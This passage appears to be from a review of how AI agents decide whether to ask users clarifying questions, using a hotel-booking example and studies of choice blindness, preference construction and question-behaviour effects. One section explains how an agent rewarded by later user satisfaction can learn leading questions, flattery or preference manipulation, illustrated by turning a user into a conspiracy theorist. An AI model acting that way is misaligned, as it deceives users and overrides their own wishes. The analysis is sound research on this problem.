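The size of the effect is in dispute. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that one reported failure to replicate it was consistent with the original. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, ran a much larger test with 316 people. Each person rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, but the difference was not statistically significant.

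Ioannidis and colleagues also compared the results of earlier experiments that used real payments. Numbers affected valuations when they were informative or when participants might have thought they were. Plainly random numbers had no effect, although only two papers, including their own, had tested this. In one older study, about a third of participants believed that even their social security number was informative. On this view, irrelevant numbers affect people's valuations because people mistake them for useful information.

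That may well be right, but it doesn't help an agent much, because the numbers in an agent's questions rarely look random. A user who reads "Would you pay €200 a night for a sea view?" will reasonably take €200 as a hint about what sea views cost. Their answer then reflects the agent's number as well as their own taste.

### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott put forward the main alternative in the 1990s. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and some incentive to discover them. Their early answers look erratic because they are still learning. If Plott is right, the intent in the standard model exists, but the user can't report it reliably at first.

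Some evidence fits this idea. Most of the students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers after someone explained the inconsistency. In the wine experiment, people traded bottles with each other and then named their minimum price again. The average gap between a person's price and their trading group's average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers take a middle position, that consumers construct their preferences when they are new to something and experience makes those preferences steadier.

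But stability alone can't settle the question, since practice would also steady a preference that started out arbitrary. A better test is to give separate groups different starting prices and see whether their bids converge. Ariely and colleagues did this with an auction in which groups of six to eight people competed to be paid for listening to the noise. Within each group, bids drew closer together over nine rounds. But groups that had started with a suggestion of 10 cents bid an average of 67 cents for the longest noise, while those that had started with $1 bid $2.11, and that gap did not close. The agreement within each group therefore didn't reveal a value common to all of them. The wine traders may also have copied each other, or used each other's prices to work out what the bottle cost in the shops.

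Experience doesn't always prevent these reversals either. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. But in all these experiments people had to put a price on something, which is when preferences seem weakest. Someone who has stayed in both kinds of hotel a dozen times probably knows which they like. An agent is more likely to meet a constructed preference when the user is new to the subject, or when the agent asks for a number.

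### When people defend a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers named this *choice blindness*. If people look up their preferences in memory, they should notice when someone hands them the face they rejected.

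Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better chatbot reply in 20 pairs. For four of those pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The reply shown in its place stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

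Wu's analysis of what these people wrote suggests that only some of them lacked a preference in the first place.

| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The reply they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped reply | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

In about a third of cases, then, the original choice had left a trace, even though the participant raised no objection. Nine people who had reported none of their swaps described the trick afterwards. Some may have suspected a fault in the website and carried on. The exact shares are uncertain because language models made these classifications, though Wu checked them by hand.

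The 21% who justified the swapped text show that people can produce reasons on demand, but not whether they had reasons for their first choice. A person can pick a reply for a good reason and forget, a page later, which of two unfamiliar texts it was. Showing people the same pair again, without swapping the texts, could test whether they choose the same reply. Wu lists this as future work. The preferences were probably weak to begin with, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, slightly better than chance. In earlier studies of moral and political attitudes, people caught between a third and a half of the swaps. Someone who asked for a city hotel would surely notice a booking on the beach.

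The result gives an agent two reasons for caution about less obvious details. If the agent misrecords a user's answer and then shows them a summary, their silence is weak evidence that the summary is right. And if it asks users to explain their choices, they may explain a choice it has wrongly attributed to them. Keswani and colleagues suggested asking people for their reasons to find out why their kidney-allocation choices had drifted, but some of those reasons may be invented.

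### COPREF and the shopper who needs help to decide

Most agents that ask questions assume the user could answer any of them. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) call this the assumption of an expert user and offer a model called COPREF in its place. Their example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread). Asking this person what lug depth they want is pointless until someone explains what it does.

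In COPREF, the user starts with preferences about only some of the product's features and forms more as the conversation goes on. The features fall into three types, which come from the economics of consumer information. The user can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as size, as soon as the agent asks. For an *experience feature*, they need to see examples first. For a *credence feature*, such as the type of fabric, they need an explanation. At the end, the user judges the agent's recommendations using only the features they have formed a preference about.

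Saracay and colleagues tested these ideas on 25 people, mostly young, who imagined shopping for a sweater. They were asked about ten features, including price, neckline and material. For each, they could answer directly, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

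These figures probably overstate how often a real preference formed, because the researchers counted any text a participant typed as a preference. Andersen and colleagues showed that people also type opinions of organisations that don't exist. The study had no comparison group that was only asked the question a second time, and it didn't check whether people held the same preference a day later or liked a sweater that matched it. It does show that many people will decline to answer a plain question when they can see some examples instead.

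The model's main use is in COSHOP, a shopping benchmark with 100 simulated users for each of three catalogues: clothes, films and books. Each user has a target item, taken from the purchases or ratings of a real customer, and starts the conversation aware of only a few of its features. The agent has up to five turns to talk, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to find them out in conversation.

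That drop combines two difficulties, because the agent has only a few turns to draw out many preferences and plain questions can't elicit most of them. In a separate comparison that isolates the second difficulty, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with users who could state any preference when asked, and 27.7% with COPREF users. All five models in the study asked questions and showed examples, but none offered explanations unprompted, so they never reached the features that required one. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what users had already said.

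Two of the model's simplifications make the agent's job easier than it would be with people: a single example or explanation is enough to form a preference, and the user never forgets or revises it. However, the benchmark's rule for sorting features into types may make the job too hard. The rule compares each customer's past purchases with the catalogue, and it let only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers state a price limit when asked. The other 86 needed examples or an explanation, although Saracay and colleagues give price as a typical search feature. Most real shoppers can say what they want to spend, so the sorting rule may explain part of the fall in success.

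The benchmark's most important simplification is that it fixes the target item before the conversation starts. The user's preferences are the features of that item, whatever the agent says. The agent can affect when the user becomes aware of a preference, but not what the preference is. Despite its name, COPREF is therefore closer to Plott's discovered preferences than to the arbitrary prices of Ariely and colleagues. The benchmark also counts any other item as a failure, even one the user would have liked just as much, so in terms of the hotel example, $u$ is zero.

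### What a helpful question can add

COSHOP shows what happens when users have a real need but can't yet put it into words. With clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target in its five recommendations for 65% of users, but only 56% of users picked it, so some users saw the right item and didn't recognize it. When users were given complete descriptions and their full set of preferences, they picked the target more often than the agent had ranked it first. In another test, replacing a smaller model's descriptions of its example items with full lists of features raised its success rate from 36% to 46%, with the same model still doing the searching.

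The same gain can appear in the hotel example. Suppose that 30% of users know which hotel they want, 30% would be equally happy with either, and 40% would be much happier in one of them but can't tell which until they see photographs and a map. Suppose also that users in this last group answer "not sure" to a plain question, and that 70% of them would be better off in the centre. A plain "centre or sea?" helps only the first group, so it is worth 0.9 points, less than the 1 point of effort it takes to answer. If the agent shows both hotels, the last group can also choose correctly, and the value rises to 2.1 points. Even if looking at the pictures raises the effort to 1.5 points, the net gain is 0.6. If the examples work for only 85% of the last group, the net gain is 0.42.

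An agent that considered only plain questions would book the centre at once and miss this. But the calculation depends on what the pictures do for the 40%. If those users would have been equally happy in either hotel, and the pictures just prompt them to name one, the value stays at 0.9 and the agent loses 0.6 points by showing them. The conversation would look the same in both cases, because the user would be unsure, see some examples and make a choice.

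## What if the question changes what the user wants or does?

Pictures of both hotels can help an undecided user form a preference, but they can also change the mind of a user who had already decided. For example, a user who wanted a hotel in the centre might hear the agent mention the sea, imagine the beach and want the hotel by the sea instead. This is a *preference shift*, a change in an existing preference caused by the question or by how the agent asked it.

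Questions can also change what users do without changing what they want. After answering two questions about a trip, a user may feel that the agent has understood them and only skim the booking it proposes. The standard calculation includes neither effect.

### How asking can leave a user worse off

The proof that information cannot hurt relies on the agent still being able to do what it would have done without asking. But a question that changes the user's preferences can make that action less valuable.

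Suppose that asking "centre or sea?" makes 40% of the users who wanted the centre want the sea instead, so the share who want the centre falls from 70% to 42%. Judged by the preferences users hold at the time, booking the centre for everyone scores an average of 7 points before the question and 4.2 after it. If the sea hotel turns out to be full, the agent has to book the centre anyway, and 28% of users are disappointed with a hotel they would have been happy with if the agent hadn't asked. The effort of answering takes off another point, so asking lowers the average score from 7 to 3.2.

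When both hotels have rooms, the value of asking depends on which preferences count. The agent books whichever hotel each user names. Judged by the preferences users hold when they travel, every booking is right, so the bookings are worth 10, compared with 7 for booking the centre without asking. The value of information is 3 and the net value of asking is 2, so the agent should ask. Judged by the preferences users held before the question, the booking is right only for the 42% who still want the centre and the 30% who wanted the sea all along. The bookings are then worth 7.2, so the value of information is 0.2, the net value of asking is −0.8, and the agent should book the centre without asking.

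If the question moves a share $s$ of the users who wanted the centre, the value of information by their earlier preferences is

$$10(1-0.7s) - 7 = 3 - 7s,$$

so asking is worthwhile only when $s$ is below about 0.29. By the later preferences it is 3 whatever $s$ is, even if the question converts every user to the sea.

The agent may not notice the shift. If it kept count, it would find that 58% of users choose the sea, when it expected 30%. But it would see the same result if nobody had changed their mind and its original estimate had been wrong.

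### Does asking change what people do?

Asking people about a behaviour can change how likely they are to do it, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. In *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, Morwitz and colleagues (1993) found that people were more likely to buy a product after being asked once whether they intended to. In a sample of more than 40,000 people, one question about buying a car raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. Repeated questions made people with little intention of buying less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people with experience of the product.

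The question can also affect which option people choose. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996), in *The Effect of Measuring Intent on Brand-Level Purchase Behavior*, found that car owners who were asked about their buying intentions became more likely to buy the brand they already had. A hotel agent's question might make users more likely to choose the kind of place they usually book.

Later reviews found smaller effects. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found that asking had an average effect on behaviour of 0.24 standard deviations. Small studies with large effects were suspiciously common, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published. A statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.15. The effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than in the field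 (0.17), and it faded with time. The effect was 0.34 for consumer purchases and about zero for risky or undesirable behaviour.

Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants and found an effect of only 0.06. For six of the trials, the researchers had *preregistered* their methods, or published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. These six showed no effect (−0.02), while the other 37 showed an effect of 0.09. But the trials that Miles and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias still showed an effect of 0.07. They conclude that the effect is real but small and inconsistent.

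These figures may understate the effect an agent's question can have. Two of the largest preregistered trials added questionnaires to letters about bowel screening or health checks, then measured attendance over the next six months. By contrast, an agent asks moments before an easy choice, and Wood and colleagues found larger effects for easier behaviours and shorter delays.

A standard conversion from effect sizes to odds gives a rough idea of what these effects would mean for the hotel. The table assumes that 30% of people wanted the sea before being asked, and that the question pushes people only towards it.

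| Estimate | Effect size | Share who want the sea after the question | Value of information by earlier preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health trials | 0.06 | 32% | 2.8 |
| All behaviours, corrected for missing studies | 0.15 | 36% | 2.4 |
| All behaviours, uncorrected | 0.24 | 40% | 2.0 |
| Consumer purchases | 0.34 | 44% | 1.6 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.38 | 46% | 1.4 |

In every row, an answer is still worth more than the 1 point of effort it takes. The question would reverse the decision only if it raised the share who want the sea to 50%, an effect of about 0.47. The 40% shift in the earlier example is an effect of about 0.65, so an ordinary question probably doesn't move people that much. But most of this research measured whether people did something at all, not which of two options they chose. It also didn't test an agent that can tailor its wording to the person or keep asking over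 months.

Researchers also disagree about why the effect occurs. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) sorts the explanations into four groups. A question may bring an existing attitude to mind, make people uncomfortable about the gap between what they do and what they think they should do, make the action easier to think about, or activate an intention. The analysis covered 104 studies and found some support for each group. Wood and colleagues tested several of the same explanations and found little support for any.

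How an agent should phrase its questions depends partly on why questions influence people. In an experiment by Spangenberg and colleagues with new brands of ice cream, asking about one brand affected what people did later, but asking about two brands, or about ice cream in general, did not. If that result holds more widely, asking "centre or sea?" should influence fewer users than asking "would you like to be by the sea?"

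The effect can also make answers look more reliable than they were. An article on the marketing website MarketingProfs summarises three studies of grocery, car and computer purchases. Researchers estimated the buying intentions of people who had taken a survey and of similar people who hadn't. The correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% greater in the surveyed group. Among customers of a French online grocer, each extra point of intention on a five-point scale was worth €52.71 in profit if the customer had taken the survey and €23.95 if not.

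A hotel agent might estimate its users' error rate by checking whether people who said "sea" went on to enjoy the sea. But the question itself could have caused some of that agreement, in which case the agent would overestimate how accurately the answers reflected what users wanted before it asked.

### When the wording changes only the answer

A differently worded question may get a different answer from a user who wants the same thing. An algorithm that learns from people's choices between two outputs has to assume some rule by which people turn their values into choices. Researchers usually adjust the assumed rule to fit people, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to use the effect of wording to get people to follow the rule.

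Participants learned a driving game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching a goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. A path that stops to collect coins may have more points so far than one that heads straight for the goal. People could reasonably choose either, depending on whether they judged the points earned so far or the quality of the driving.

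One experiment varied only the wording of a question, with nine people per version. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the path with more points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted choices towards the path with better driving, but not significantly.

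A follow-up with ten people per wording added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers wanted people to consider both the points and where the vehicle ended up, so they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The shift in the intended direction was not significant, but the wording unintentionally produced a significant shift towards the path with the better decisions. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few people, but the result suggests that a designer can't easily predict how a new wording will change people's choices.

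Information shown beside the options had a much clearer effect. In another experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen showed a number for each path, either its points or how far it fell short of the best possible driving. Nobody told participants to use the number, but their choices shifted to match it more closely. A hotel agent that shows a review score next to each option might have the same effect.

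Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their study changed how participants expressed their values, not the values themselves, because all the participants knew the scoring rules. If so, the response model can account for wording, as long as the agent knows what effect each wording has. The model can represent a user who says "sea" when asked which hotel would be more fun and "centre" when asked which is more sensible. But hotel guests have no scoring rules, so if they answer differently after a change of wording, it is much harder to tell whether they want something different.

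### Checking less after answering

Zheng and colleagues tested whether clarifying questions affect how carefully people check what the assistant does next. In their main study, 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions. Every decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and a preference that the instructions left open. The assistant asked half the participants about two of the open preferences before it responded. For the other half, it responded immediately and filled in the preferences at random.

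One of the three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In one task, for example, the user was buying a smart lock that had to be in place within a week, and the assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. If they said yes, a faulty response could follow that answer but miss the deadline by recommending a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

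| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who answered the assistant's questions accepted more faulty responses than the group without questions, mainly when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of responses with a mistake in one of those parts, and 43% when the mistake was in the part the assistant hadn't mentioned. The group without questions accepted 39% of faulty responses.

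Several other measures showed no significant difference between the groups. Participants who answered questions did not trust the assistant more or open its sources less often. They described the planted mistake in 30% of faulty cases, compared with 38% in the other group, and later said they had noticed it in 40% of cases, compared with 50%. Both differences were in the expected direction but could be due to chance. Participants who answered questions did feel better understood and felt less need to double-check.

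The higher acceptance rates don't prove that people became careless, because the two groups received different responses. In the group without questions, the assistant guessed everyone's preferences, so people had more reason to ask for changes. Requests based on taste fell from 19% of responses to 11% when the assistant asked questions. People who had already thought about the options may also have read faster. But people who answered questions described 23% of the mistakes near a question and 37% of the others. Because this comparison counts only mistakes people described, it is better evidence that they checked less carefully where the assistant had asked. It still can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of seeing their own answer in the response.

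To see what this could do to the hotel decision, suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the booking contains an unrelated error, such as the wrong dates, and that missing it loses 10 points. If asking a question makes users 13 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty booking, the expected loss is

$$0.2 \times 0.13 \times 10 = 0.26$$

points per exchange. The net value of asking falls from 2 to 1.74, so the agent should still ask. This is only an illustration, and it may be too high, because users who reject a booking don't always find the error. If the 8-point difference in how often people described the mistake is real and is a better guide, the loss is 0.16. Users also save some reading time, which is a benefit when the booking is right.

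The loss grows with the stakes. If a missed error loses 100 points, as it might when a wheelchair user arrives at a hotel with no lift, the 13-point increase adds an expected loss of 2.6 points, which is more than the question is worth.

### Which preferences should count?

The value of the question in the preference-shift example was 3 by one set of preferences and 0.2 by another, and the formula can't choose between them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice with a model in which the user's evaluation of an action depends on their current state of mind, $\theta$. Here $\theta$ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the system's actions can change it. If $R_\theta$ is the score that a user in state $\theta$ gives to an action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, a system could try to maximise either

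$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t).$$

The left-hand sum scores everything by the user's initial state of mind, while the right-hand sum scores each step by the user's state of mind at that step. A third option is to score the whole history by the user's final state of mind.

Judging a system by the user's initial preferences can trap users in views they would have outgrown, though it seems safe because the system gets no credit for changing someone's mind to suit itself. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because the user endorsed them at the start. This standard can still reward influence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one, and he then hates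 the life. The assistant should keep him at it if it is judged by his original preferences.

Judging an agent by the user's later preferences takes account of what the user has come to want, including as a result of learning. The objection is that it counts every change equally, however it came about. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, although she would have been horrified by this when she made the request.

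A possible compromise is to use the preferences the user would have had without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, such as when the weather forecast improves between booking and travel. But the system gets no credit for helping someone learn something they wouldn't have learned alone. And once the agent has asked, nobody can observe what the user would have wanted if it hadn't.

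Others would use informed preferences, meaning what the user would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. In the hotel example, the value of asking then depends on why users changed their minds. Suppose the question reminded them of something true, such as how much they enjoy swimming, so that the 58% who now want the sea really would be happier there. The better blind booking is now the sea, but it is worth only 5.8, so asking is worth 4.2. If they were just carried away by the picture of a beach, their informed preference is still the centre and asking is worth 0.2.

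| Preferences that count | Booking after asking | Best booking without asking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held before the question | 7.2 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Held at the time of the trip | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Informed, if the question reminded users of something true | 10 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Informed, if users were carried away | 7.2 | 7 | 0.2 |

The agent sees the same answers in the last two rows, so somebody has to decide what the informed preference is. If the designer decides, the designer's judgment replaces the user's.

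*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper by Kanwal and Tran (2026), proposes asking how a preference changed instead of choosing one moment to measure it. Its conditions include reflective endorsement of the change, sound information behind it, and limits on manipulation. These fit the intuition that a reminder about swimming is acceptable and a flattering sales pitch isn't. But Alice would endorse her change too, because the soothing that changed her diet also changed how she judges it. So reflective endorsement helps only if the influence has left the user's judgment intact.

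### Why an agent might learn to ask leading questions

An agent can affect its own score if that score depends on how satisfied users are afterwards. Suppose it is good at finding central hotels, which are worth 9 points on average to users who want the centre, but bad at finding hotels by the sea, which are worth 5 to users who want the sea. A neutral question gets everyone the right kind of hotel, for an average of

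$$0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 5 = 7.8.$$

Now suppose the agent asks, "Most people find the centre more convenient. Would that suit you?", and this persuades half of the users who wanted the sea. Average satisfaction rises to 8.4 when measured afterwards, but falls to 7.05 when judged by the preferences users held before the question, because 15% of users now get a hotel they hadn't wanted. The later score is higher because the question made users easier to satisfy, even though the agent is no better at finding hotels.

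This can happen without the agent planning to manipulate anyone. If training reinforces whatever wording leads to higher ratings, the agent will learn to ask the leading question. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple model in which influence permanently changes the user from one state of mind to another. If the user's average score can be higher after the change than the best achievable without it, a system that maximises scores as the user gives them will do best by changing the user, provided it plans far enough ahead.

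In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one loses 100 points by his original preferences, and each later one gains 100 points by his new preferences. Over three or more steps, a system that counts Bob's satisfaction at each step scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

Planning over a shorter horizon may remove this incentive, because the system no longer benefits from changes whose rewards come later. But a leading question can influence the user in a single step. A system with a short horizon can also fail to account for later harm, as when clickbait gets a click but eventually loses the viewer's trust.

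These results come from small theoretical examples, so they do not show how often agents learn to ask leading questions. Carroll and colleagues cite flattery by language models as an existing behaviour that fits the theory, since people usually rate a response after reading it and flattery can raise the rating. The value-of-information agents described earlier have less incentive to change the user's intent when they choose a question, because their calculations treat that intent as fixed. Training the underlying language models could still introduce this incentive.

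### When a change of mind is welcome

An agent that refused to influence users at all could not give some of the help they welcome. Many people use a tutor or a therapist because they want to change. An agent that explained what tread depth does for a hiking boot would change what a shopper asks for, and most shoppers would be grateful.

Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing influence when it leaves the user at least as well off as if the system had done nothing, judged by every set of preferences the user might come to hold. They call this *unambiguous desirability*. The hiking boots example probably passes, since the shopper wants to avoid slipping both before and after the explanation and is better off by that standard. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist fails because he would have objected beforehand.

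The rule's weakness is its caution. When a user's possible selves disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only option it allows. Carroll and colleagues also show that the mathematics alone can't always identify good influence, because changing Bob's mind can look like a favour when the story is different but the numbers are the same.

If we apply the rule to averages in the hotel example, it rules out a question that changes the minds of 40% of the users who wanted the centre, because asking leaves users 0.8 points worse off by their earlier preferences. If the question changes the minds of only 10% of them, asking has a net value of 1.3 points by the earlier preferences and 2 by the later ones. The 7% of users who changed their minds would still be worse off by their earlier preferences, but asking is better on average by both standards. An agent whose questions change few users' minds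 can therefore often decide whether to ask without first settling which preferences count.

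## Do these failures make an agent ask too often or too seldom?

Most of the failures described so far make an agent ask too often, because an agent that trusts its users too much overestimates how useful their answers will be. Others make it ask too seldom, and one false assumption can cause both mistakes in the same conversation. The table lists the failures with their limits in the hotel example.

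| What happens | What the agent wrongly assumes | Mistake | Asking is worthwhile when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users answer wrongly | Every answer is right | Asks too often | Fewer than 20% of answers are wrong |
| Users answer better than expected | Many answers are wrong | Asks too seldom | Same limit of 20% |
| Users repeat a mistake | Each repeat is new evidence | Repeats one question too often, then feels too sure to ask others | Errors are independent (at a 20% error rate, rechecking "sea" then gains 0.26 points, but loses 0.38 if errors persist) |
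| Users approve without reading | Approval shows consent | Asks too often | Fewer than two thirds of users who should object approve anyway |
| Preferences depend on the occasion | One preference fits every trip | Asks too seldom | No fixed limit (the agent becomes 99% sure and is wrong every summer) |
| The preference changes before the trip | The answer will stay true | Asks too often | The chance of a change is below 25%, if 10% of answers are wrong |
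| Users don't know and guess | Users know the answer | Asks too often | Fewer than 40% don't know |
| Users would like either hotel | One hotel is wrong for each user | Asks too often | Fewer than two thirds are indifferent |
| Users need examples to decide | A plain question is the only option | Asks too seldom | The agent shows both hotels (worth 2.1 points, against 0.9 for a plain question) |
| The question changes the preference | Intent is fixed | Asks too often, judged by earlier preferences | Fewer than 29% of those who wanted the centre switch |
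| Users check less after answering | Asking has no side effects | Asks too often | A missed error loses less than about 77 points, if 20% of bookings contain one |
| Users correct mistakes later | The booking is final | Asks too often | Users correct fewer than 62.5% of mistakes, if 10% of answers are wrong and a correction costs 2 |

### Needless questions and bad bookings

When answers are unreliable, a trusting agent can lose points both by asking and by following the answer. Asking never loses it more than the 1 point deducted for the question. Following the answer starts to lose points at an error rate of 30%, and that loss grows by 1 point for every further 10 percentage points. At an error rate of 50%, the agent loses 1 point by asking and another 2 by following the answer.

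The difference matters more at higher stakes. Suppose the right hotel is worth 1,000 points and asking a question still subtracts 1. If 35% of answers are wrong, asking wastes only 1 point, but following the answers loses 50. If only 5% are wrong, an agent that books without asking gives up 249 points. A needless question is therefore usually the least harmful mistake, unless the question itself changes what users want or how carefully they check the booking.

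### How failures combine

An agent that believes every answer can overvalue its first question and undervalue its second. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong. The agent values the first answer at 3 points, but it is worth only 1. If the user says "sea", the agent becomes certain and assigns no value to asking again, although a second answer would be worth 1.68 points if errors are independent.

Agents do stop asking questions too early. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied an agent that turns requests such as "rank the products" into database queries. They told the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, to plan its questions before asking any. On one set of tasks, it planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3. After a few answers or a look at the database, it often became confident and dropped the remaining questions without judging them irrelevant. When the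 researchers made it either ask or explicitly discard every planned question, it covered 87.5% of the known gaps in the requests, up from 80.8%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier benchmark, ClarifyMT-Bench, where ten language models asked too few questions and the problem worsened as the dialogue went on.

A wrong answer can also misdirect later questions. If a user taps "sea" by accident and the agent then asks which beach they prefer, answering takes effort but can't correct the booking. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a chain of five questions that build on each other gets all the right answers only 59% of the time, and a chain of ten only 35%. To recover from a mistake, an agent has to keep giving the other options some probability after each answer, as the Battleship agents did.

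It is less clear whether people make more mistakes when they are asked more questions. The error rate in the product-search study stayed about level, but the testers who saw permission prompts caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The questions also tend to get worse as the agent asks more of them. When Li, Gong and colleagues told their agent to ask ten questions per request, an average of 4.8 addressed a known gap, 2.9 were unimportant, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. The simulated user could recognise the unanswerable questions, but a real person might guess. Even so, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 88.9% when the agent asked ten questions instead of two, so asking too little was the bigger problem with this cooperative user.

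Suppose a user is booking several unrelated weekends, and their error rate starts at 10% and rises by 3 percentage points with each question because of fatigue. The first question has a net value of 1 point, the fourth 0.1, and the fifth −0.2. Asking a trivial question at the start would reduce the value of every later one by 0.3 points. An agent that evaluates one question at a time doesn't account for this reduction.

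### Close calls and actions that can't be undone

A small mistake about the user changes the agent's decision only near the threshold. If 22% of answers are wrong and the agent thinks the figure is 17%, it asks when it shouldn't and loses 0.2 points. If 5% are wrong and it thinks the figure is 10%, it asks anyway and loses nothing. Wrong decisions are easy to make near the threshold, but the loss is small, at least in the hotel example. The loss is larger when the stakes are high. With 1,000 points at stake, an agent that estimates an error rate of 28% when the true rate is 32% will ask, follow the answers and lose 21 points on average.

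Timing matters too, because an agent that has started work may have taken steps it can't reverse. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, model this with a commitment $C(t)$, the share of the actions taken by time $t$ that depend on the missing information. They assume that

$$\mathrm{VoI}(t) \le \mathrm{VoI}(0)\,(1-C(t)).$$

In the hotel example with an error rate of 10%, the answer is worth 2 points at the start. Once $C(t)$ passes one half, the answer is worth less than the penalty for asking.

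Gulati and colleagues tested the idea by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in a task. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts 78% of the time if they got the information a tenth of the way through, 39% if they got it 70% of the way through, and 40% if they never got it. Information about inputs, such as which data to use, stayed useful for longer. But when agents got it 90% of the way through, the success rate was 25%, compared with 33% when they never got it, perhaps because they disrupted work they had already done. On code-repair tasks, however, telling agents about a missing rule near the end still raised success from 56% to 68%. Some of these comparisons involve few tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

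### When users can correct the agent later

If users can fix a wrong booking, the agent has less reason to ask first. Suppose they correct 80% of wrong bookings and each correction costs 2 points. A wrong booking is then worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 on average instead of 0. Booking the centre at once is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 6.4 = 8.92.$$

If the agent asks and 10% of answers are wrong, the booking is worth

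$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6.4 = 9.64.$$

Subtracting 1 for the question leaves 8.64, so the agent should book at once. Without corrections, asking would be worth 9 − 1 = 8 and booking at once 7, so the agent should ask. If users correct a share $r$ of mistakes, the answer is worth $2 - 1.6r$, which is less than the 1 subtracted for the question when $r$ is above 62.5%.

REVOIR accounts for later corrections, so it asked fewer questions when the simulated user could provide them. With the smaller Llama model, none of the other methods Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared adapted this way. An agent that asks until it is sure enough went from 3.9 questions per conversation to 9.9, plus 2 corrections, because its rule doesn't include the possibility that the user might fix a mistake later.

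However, REVOIR's calculation assumes, in effect, that users catch every mistake. It sets the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of its most likely hypothesis. For the hotel, that is 30%, the same as the chance that booking the centre is wrong. If users catch no mistakes, the agent still books at once and scores 7 when it could have scored 8.

A small pilot by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggests that people miss mistakes. Annotators played the user in recorded conversations and were given a description of what the user meant. They were satisfied with 10 of the 18 final answers that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those 10 conflicted with the description. If they were right to reject the other eight, they caught eight of 14 bad answers, or 57%. The annotators were judging answers to someone else's questions, and people may be more careful with their own.

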